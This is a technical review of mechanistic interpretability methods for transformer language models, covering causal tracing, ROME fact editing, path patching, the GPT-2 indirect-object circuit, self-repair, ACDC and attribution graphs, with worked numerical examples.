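Wang also looked for directions that many heads use by summing each direction's scores with all the attention matrices, the embeddings and the unembedding. From the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang selected the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Deleting these two directions, as described in the first section for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, removed 82 to 96% of copying across six models. Selecting by position matters, because deleting the two directions with the highest totals in Pythia-160m removed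 only 46% of copying.

The deletions made all six models worse at predicting ordinary text. They also don't show that copied tokens travel through just two dimensions, because they could instead disrupt copying by removing position information that its attention step depends on. Removing the same directions at every layer assumes that the layers share coordinates, which the composition score doesn't require. The method also doesn't always work from weights alone. The Pythia models have no position embeddings, so Wang had to estimate their position information from activations.

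Rotary embeddings also complicate the map. They rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between two tokens, which Merullo and colleagues say prevents a clean calculation of Q- and K-composition scores. Wang's formula leaves out the rotation, so the Pythia scores describe those heads' attention only approximately.

The map also has the same main limitation as virtual weights. It shows which connections the weights allow, but Wang says it doesn't show which ones a model uses on a given input.

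### Interference weights

Some large connections don't help the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies what Anthropic's researchers call interference weights, which are virtual weights between interpretable parts of a model that are irrelevant to its behavior or make it worse.

They arise because a model has to fit many connections into a stream with few dimensions. Suppose the toy model's vocabulary had a third token, C, with the unembedding vector (2, 1), which is the sum of A's vector, (1, 1), and B's, (1, 0). Anything that raises A's logit by 2 without changing B's must also raise C's by 2, even if C never makes sense in that position.

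Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They wrote out the virtual weights that connect its tokens, positions, output logits and features extracted from its feed-forward layer. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one for "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight changes the prediction, it increases the loss. The weight does little damage in practice because other paths lower the same logit.

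Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight affects the model's output, which they call effectiveness, and whether it lowers or raises the loss, which they call helpfulness. A weight's size did not reliably predict either. The large weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text made sense, since they promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic script. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

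Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. But in a random sample, nearly half of all weights helped on average, so even this tiny model would have tens of millions of useful weights to interpret. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better features would reduce this number more than ranking the weights better would.

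Interference could affect Wang's map too, especially its connections between single neurons, which are scored only by the cosine between two vectors. GPT-2 small has 2,066 neuron pairs with a score of at least 0.5, while chance would produce none. On ordinary text, the activity of the two neurons in these pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so these connections are active. But two neurons can be active together even if the connection between them doesn't help the model.

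Wang got better evidence from an ablation. Removing the 1,000 neurons with the strongest connections to GPT-2's induction heads reduced the model's copying by 19.5%, while removing random sets of neurons reduced it by 0.1%. The weights therefore help locate neurons that matter, but it takes an intervention to confirm that those neurons matter. Anthropic's researchers originally turned to attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt at a time, to avoid interference weights.

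## Causal tracing of facts: swapping activations between runs

Researchers often find out which activations a model relies on by swapping them between runs. In activation patching, they save an activation while the model processes one input and put it in place of the corresponding activation while the model processes another. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on a normal prompt (the clean run) and 0.1 on a prompt with a scrambled key word (the corrupted run). Putting one clean activation into the corrupted run raises the probability to 0.5. The share of the effect recovered is then

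(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

A share of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a share of 1 means it fully restored the answer. As with an ablation, the measured effect includes effects through later components.

### Two sources older than the framework

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took the idea from the study of cause and effect. A drug for a disease may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

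They applied this to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to its value from the "man" prompt. They measured the direct effect by changing the prompt to "man" and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

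In GPT-2 small, swapping all the neurons at once had an average effect of 112.3, but the effects of swapping them one at a time added up to only 4.0. The neurons here are the entries of each layer's output vector, so they are part of what Elhage and colleagues later called the residual stream.

Vig and colleagues discuss residual connections in one short paragraph. They noticed that an entry often had a similar effect in successive layers, which could be a coincidence or a result of the residual connections. They compared the number of matches before and after shuffling the entries, and the matches looked less like chance in higher layers. They concluded that the model converges on a representation. This conclusion is close to the iterative estimation that Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks, and it doesn't involve components reading from or writing to a channel.

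In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it first adds the first two and stores their sum at some location. We give it 1, 2 and 3, but replace the contents of that location with what it held when the inputs were 4, 5 and 6. If we are right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They call this replacement an interchange intervention and credit it to a 2020 paper by Geiger and two coauthors.

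Geiger and colleagues used the method on a BERT model that judges how two sentences relate logically. A probe, a classifier trained to extract information from activations, could recover the relation between the sentences' object phrases from nearly every location they checked. Interchange interventions showed that the model used this information in the way the algorithm predicts at only a few of those locations. Their formal account describes both BERT and an LSTM as a grid of vectors in which each row depends on the previous one, and it does not include residual connections.

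### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for stored facts using a version of patching they called causal tracing. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model from the logit lens post, completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings and lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the clean state at one layer and one position.

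Restoring the last layer's activation at the last position fully recovers the original prediction, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Surprisingly, restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject also helps recover it, even though they occur well before the model produces its answer.

| Restored at the last subject token | Average gain in probability | Share of total effect |
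|---|---|---|
| Whole state at layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten layers | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | 1.6 points | 9% |

The last two rows cover ten layers each because restoring a single feed-forward or attention output usually had a negligible effect. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring its outputs in ten layers around layer 32 raised the average probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

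To test the role of the feed-forward layers, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject's position but froze the feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. The early states therefore seem to work by providing input to the middle feed-forward layers.

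From this, they propose that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the state, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last position in the prompt. This describes the average prompt, but individual prompts can differ. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows", the first word of the name rather than the last.

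### What a swap assumes about the network

Researchers can replace a whole state in any network that computes its vectors in some order, by overwriting one vector and letting the calculation continue. This doesn't require additivity or linear access. It also doesn't require layers to share coordinates, because researchers insert the clean state at the same layer it came from.

Causal tracing uses additivity to separate attention from feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues write the state with the same additive equation as in the first section. Because the state is a sum, restoring a feed-forward output changes the state by the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs and leaves the other terms unchanged. They cite the original 2017 transformer paper for background, and Elhage and colleagues only for evidence that attention copies information.

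However, the effects of restoring individual components do not always sum to the full effect on the answer. Suppose corruption makes the toy model's attention head write nothing, which leaves its feed-forward neuron inactive and both logits at 1. In the clean run, A leads B by 3. If we restore only the feed-forward output, the final vector is (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1) and A leads by 1, a third of the full effect. If we restore only the head's output, the neuron becomes active again and A leads by 3, the full effect. The two shares total 133% because the head's share includes its effect through the neuron.

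Causal tracing could have existed without the 2021 framework, since both of its sources came earlier. The framework's vocabulary entered this line of work later. For example, *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for tracing and editing facts and describes the residual stream in the framework's terms.

### Rewriting one fact

If the middle feed-forward layers store facts, changing their weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats a feed-forward layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value v is the layer's output. (In the account by Geva and colleagues, each neuron has its own key and value.)

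To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for an output v that would produce that answer. It then changes the matrix to

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C measures how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text, which helps limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For example, let W and C both be the identity, with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and it still sends (0, 1) to itself because that input is orthogonal to k. The edit relies on the layer writing linearly to the residual stream.

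On a set of deliberately false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the original answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to rewordings best when made at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest feed-forward effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

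The methods can also be used outside attention and feed-forward layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, an architecture without attention. Mamba also has residual connections, so the results can't show whether such edits would work without them.

### Does locating a fact help to change it?

On average, editing works well at the layers where tracing finds large effects, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this pattern doesn't hold for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and measured how well ROME could overwrite each one at different layers. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at a layer where tracing finds a large effect for that fact. However, the correlation between tracing effect and edit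 success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain within most layers. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the one layer where ROME did badly. But Hase and colleagues report the same mismatch with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

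They also tested whether tracing would predict editing success better if the editing task were more like tracing. In their Fact Forcing task, they add noise to the subject, and the edit has to restore the right answer. Tracing effects slightly predicted editing success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to localize information. Their result mainly undermines the inference that a model stores a fact wherever editing can change it. An edit can add a signal strong enough to override a fact stored elsewhere, so its success is weak evidence about where the model normally retrieves the fact from.

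Benz and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL on the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" and found the first sign of South Africa among the top ten tokens at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", that word was already the top token at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, one would expect "Germany" to appear at about the same depth as the original answer.

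They also found that tracing can depend on wording. Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris gave peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20, and two about the Space Needle gave peaks at 18 and 14. The prompts were few and hand-picked, and the peaks fall in the same broad region, but the results suggest that tracing can't reliably identify a single layer, as ROME would need it to. Editing by localization is still an active topic, and Barez and colleagues include it among the safety applications in their survey.

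### Patching a single direction

A layer's state contains much besides the fact of interest, so researchers have tried to swap only part of it. They usually can't isolate the fact by choosing individual entries, because the stream has no privileged basis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore defines distributed interchange interventions, which convert an activation to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses these interventions to test whether a network implements an algorithm.

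In the simplest case, the part to swap is one direction, given by a vector v of length one. If a and b are the activations on two prompts, patching from a into b gives

b + (v · a − v · b) v

This replaces the amount of v in b with the amount in a. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how the result can mislead. Suppose an activation has two entries and only the second affects the rest of the model. The activation is (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on the other. Replacing the whole activation (−1, 0) with (1, 0) doesn't change the model's output, because the second entry is 0 in both.

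If we instead patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, the amounts of v on the two prompts are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1), and (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The second entry has gone from 0 to 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes. The direction v combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect, with a dormant direction, which could have an effect but doesn't normally vary. This combination makes v look as if it carries the difference between the prompts.

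Feed-forward layers allow many such combinations. Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that write to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. On a task where a model must choose between two names, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes very little. They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to this error. That seems plausible because many later components read the stream, so few of its directions are likely to be disconnected from all of them.

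They also connect the problem to editing, because patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. ROME may therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The two groups also disagree about what counts as a real representation. A layer might contain two directions that both carry a feature but normally cancel, in which case a patch along one of them would reveal a real representation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility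 but find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. The example with two entries holds whichever side is right, so a successful patch along one direction needs support from other experiments. One simple check is to swap the whole activation and see whether the effect is similar.

Tests of whether a network implements an algorithm depend on a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and more flexible maps make the problem harder. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that a map can be so entangled that it gives little intuition about how the network behaves, even when every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network.

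## The indirect-object circuit: patching paths through the stream

Swapping a whole state between runs shows where a model holds information it needs. But every later component then receives a changed input, so the swap can't show which of them used the information. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a way to change what one component receives from another while leaving its other inputs unchanged. They used it to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

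"Mary" is the indirect object of the last clause, and "John", which appears twice, is the subject. The researchers generated similar prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of prompts, and an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task, reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably because its measure requires the right name to beat every other token.

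One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that are repeated and give the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. They use "circuit" to mean the components of a model, and the connections between them, that are responsible for a particular behavior.

### One component's share of the answer

Direct logit attribution gives a component's direct share of the logit difference in the same way as its share of a single logit. Researchers save the component's output h at the last position, along with the factor σ by which the final normalization divides the stream. If u_Mary and u_John are the two names' unembedding vectors, with the normalization's learned weights merged in, the component's share is

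h · (u_Mary − u_John) / σ

All the components' shares add up to the full logit difference, apart from constant terms. In the toy model from the first section, the attention head adds 2 to A's lead over B and the feed-forward layer adds 1, for a total of 3.

This calculation requires each layer to add to the stream. If layers replaced the stream instead, the final vector would have no separate term for a head in layer 9. The calculation also requires a fixed σ. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logits are linear in the layers' outputs only while σ stays constant. But σ depends on the sum of those outputs, so removing a component changes it.

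### Changing what one head receives from another

Path patching applies the same idea to any sender and receiver. It uses two prompts, the original one and a version with three unrelated names, in which no name is repeated. To test the path from one head to another head's queries, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with all heads held at their original outputs, except the sender, which gets its output from the new prompt. Let the feed-forward layers and normalization respond, and save the query that the receiver would compute.
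3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the saved query and letting everything after it respond normally. Measure the change in the logit difference.

They average the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large drop means the path carries information the model needs for the task.

Additivity lets researchers isolate a path between distant layers. If the receiver's input x includes the sender's output s, and the sender's output on the new prompt is s′, the patched input is x − s + s′, apart from any changes in the feed-forward layers between them. The other heads' outputs stay the same.

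Suppose the toy model's attention head writes nothing on the new prompt. Its output normally reaches the unembedding both directly and through the neuron. If we patch only the direct path, the neuron still adds (−1, 1), so the final vector is (0, 1) and A's lead falls from 3 to 1. If we patch only the path through the neuron, the neuron receives (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0) and stays inactive, so the final vector is (1, 2) and A's lead falls to 2. The two losses, 2 and 1, add up to the 3 lost when we patch both paths.

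Wang and colleagues would count all 3 as the head's direct effect, because they let the feed-forward layers respond. By "direct" they mean only that no other attention head lies in between.

Path patching doesn't need shared coordinates or narrow subspaces. It doesn't need linear access either, because the model recomputes whatever the receiver does with its input. Wang and colleagues present it as a generalization of Vig and colleagues' causal mediation analysis, so someone could have devised it without Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework. But the questions they asked with it, such as whether one head affects another through the second head's queries, keys or values, came from that framework.

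### Twenty-six heads

The researchers started at the logits and worked backward. This is the resulting circuit, with the heads at earlier stages first:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where "John" first appeared |
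| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | That "John" is repeated, and where |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last token | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last token | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last token | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last token | Varies, mostly names | A name, mainly if the name movers are missing |

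Path patching to the logits first identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, which give the indirect object 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The input name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong.

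The researchers then looked for what makes the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much information about the task, so they tested the queries at the last token. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, had a large effect. When the researchers patched the paths from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

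The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The results approximately fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The larger weight on position fits the later finding by Merullo and colleagues that a direction written by one of these heads encodes a place in the text rather than a particular name.

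The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering only the positions in their output produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering only the names produced less than 8%. The heads therefore pass along a pointer to the name rather than the name itself. This is unexpected for induction heads, which usually copy the token they attend to, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they produce the position signal.

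They also left the feed-forward layers intact throughout. GPT-2 could still do the task with any one of these layers removed, except the first, but not with all the layers after the first removed together. The circuit therefore describes the attention heads while much of the rest of the model is still running.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, the researchers removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the prompts with three names. Each average was over prompts from the same template, which preserves the grammar but not the information about which name is repeated. F(C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit C left, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M.

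A faithful circuit performs about as well as the full model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it kept 87% of the original value. A minimal circuit contains no irrelevant heads. For each head in the circuit, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, after those were removed, removing the head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value.

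Completeness is a harder test. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing any set of heads K from both should leave them performing about equally well, which means that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search that chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that the model can use for the task.

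A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads, and with fewer duplicate-token and induction heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. This made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but it was less complete. A circuit can score well on faithfulness while missing parts, especially if some of those parts help performance and others hurt it.

The circuit also suggested a way to cause errors. If GPT-2 avoids whichever name is repeated, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The prediction was right, but they acknowledge that someone could have found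 such examples without knowing the circuit.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, including the eight backup name movers, compensated. Anyone relying on ablation alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

The researchers suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They compared direct attribution with ablation on 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though removal also disrupts later layers. After they removed an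 attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models read ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was lost.

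Some of this repair requires no response from any other component. If σ is the final normalization factor before the removal and σ′ the factor after it, and no other component changes its output, then

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution appears to have been repaired, but only because the model divided the remaining contributions by a slightly smaller number.

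Rushing and Nanda observed this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later attention or feed-forward layer could respond. Averaged across many layers, it offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they consider rough. Researchers can limit it by freezing the normalization factor during an ablation and by not replacing outputs with zeros, which tends to change the length of the stream most.

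Other repair comes from components that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3 because the neuron no longer responds. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair, although these neurons differ between prompts.

The backup name movers may also be less specialized as backups than their name suggests. They sometimes copy names on general text even when no head has been ablated, and they also copy names when given the stream that the regular name movers read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both kinds of head respond to the same signal, and that the earlier heads usually act first, removing the need for the later ones. This resembles the iterative estimation of Greff and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to apply to every head. Previous-token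 and induction heads, for example, show little sign of self-repair.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, so removing an important head will generally still have some effect. That effect is often enough to decide whether the head belongs in the circuit. Self-repair is more likely to cause mistakes with components near the cutoff for inclusion.

### When later heads erase a contribution

Direct logit attribution has the opposite weakness, because it counts what a component wrote even if a later component erases it. Besides the "bottom" and "top" example, Janiak and colleagues constructed three more prompts on which the early head in their four-layer model, GELU-4L, wrongly appeared to help. On one, "I went to university at Michigan", the head seemed to help the model predict "State". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text again made little difference, but the same replacement drastically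 changed the contributions of four other heads that attribution had ranked highly, so those heads did depend on the prompt.

Path patching would avoid this error because it measures the difference between two prompts, so a head that writes nearly the same thing on both scores near zero. But it could still overstate the direct effect of a head whose output does vary, because it holds the other heads at their original outputs. A head that normally erases the varying output would keep subtracting the old version.

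### Searching every edge automatically

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which paths to test. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which every component has an edge to every later component. Conmy and colleagues justify the edges between distant layers by the additivity of the residual stream, citing Elhage and colleagues. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges in this graph. Most of them connect two heads, because each of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers has separate edges for queries, keys and values.

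ACDC starts at the output and tests each incoming edge in turn. It replaces the edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt and measures the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its new ones. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. It then repeats this for the remaining components, working back toward the input.

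One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. They covered all five component types in the known circuit. On the indirect-object task, ACDC found many of the known heads but missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low, because an algorithm that looks for components that improve a score tends to overlook those that reduce it.

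The result can also depend heavily on how one removes an edge. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts. The language-model tests are harder to interpret because they use circuits found by hand as the correct answer. One of these, the indirect-object circuit (1,041 edges in this graph), had already failed the hardest test of completeness.

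ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reviews, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the score, which measures how quickly the score responds to that activation. A change of 0.2 and a gradient of 3 give an estimated effect of 0.6. This assumes the score changes linearly with the activation, so later versions average the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends path patching to any set of paths.

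### Attribution graphs

Finding an edge between two feed-forward layers doesn't explain what passes along it, since each layer does many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces these layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns features, which are units that are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one, with a separate write vector for each. Training also encourages only a few features to be active at once.

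The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the feed-forward layers, the model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of a set of test prompts. That is too inaccurate to stand in for the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run, and add an error term at each layer to correct the transcoder's output. The corrected version reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

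With those values fixed, the direct effects between features are linear. The edge from one feature to another has the weight

edge = activation of the first feature × virtual weight between them

For two features at the same position, with no attention head in between, the virtual weight is the dot product of the second feature's read vector with the sum of everything the first feature writes before the second feature's layer. Suppose the first feature has an activation of 2 and writes (0, 1) at one layer and (0, ½) at the next, and the second feature reads with (0, 1). The virtual weight is then 1.5, and the edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Paths through attention heads add further terms, which include the heads' fixed attention weights and OV circuits. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold, much as the shares in direct logit attribution add up to a logit.

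The attribution graph also includes nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible output tokens and the error terms. The error nodes affect later features but have no incoming edges, so tracing a computation backward stops at them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers usually remove about 90% of the nodes, which lowers the explained share of the behavior by about 20%.

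For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph showed two main paths. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other led from Jordan's name to basketball features. Suppressing the starting features of either path greatly weakened "basketball" and had less effect on the other path, as the graph predicted. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. Predictions were fairly good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers, so the graphs are more useful as hypotheses than as proof of a mechanism.

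Freezing attention leaves a larger gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended there, which an induction head would explain. The indirect-object task would presumably have the same problem. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, so a graph could show the model copying "Mary" without showing how it ruled out "John".

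Error nodes can also obscure the interesting part of a computation. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

Attribution graphs rely on additivity and linear access. Freezing the normalization factors removes the main exception to linear access. The graphs don't need shared coordinates, because a feature has a separate write vector for each layer. They draw more on the 2021 framework than path patching does. Ameisen and colleagues trace their treatment of attention to that framework and say that it already covered essentially the same approach for feed-forward layers. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library for making these graphs with open-weight models.

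### Do circuits belong to particular tasks?

A circuit can pass an ablation test even if removing it would damage almost any other task just as much. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how specific circuits are to their tasks and how consistently a model uses the same components across examples. They studied six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used attribution to select the most important 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples.

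They ran the analysis with two attribution methods, and did it once with whole heads and feed-forward layers and once with single neurons:

| Measure | Heads and layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

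Circuits of heads and layers were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but changed from example to example. The indirect-object task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy at all. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

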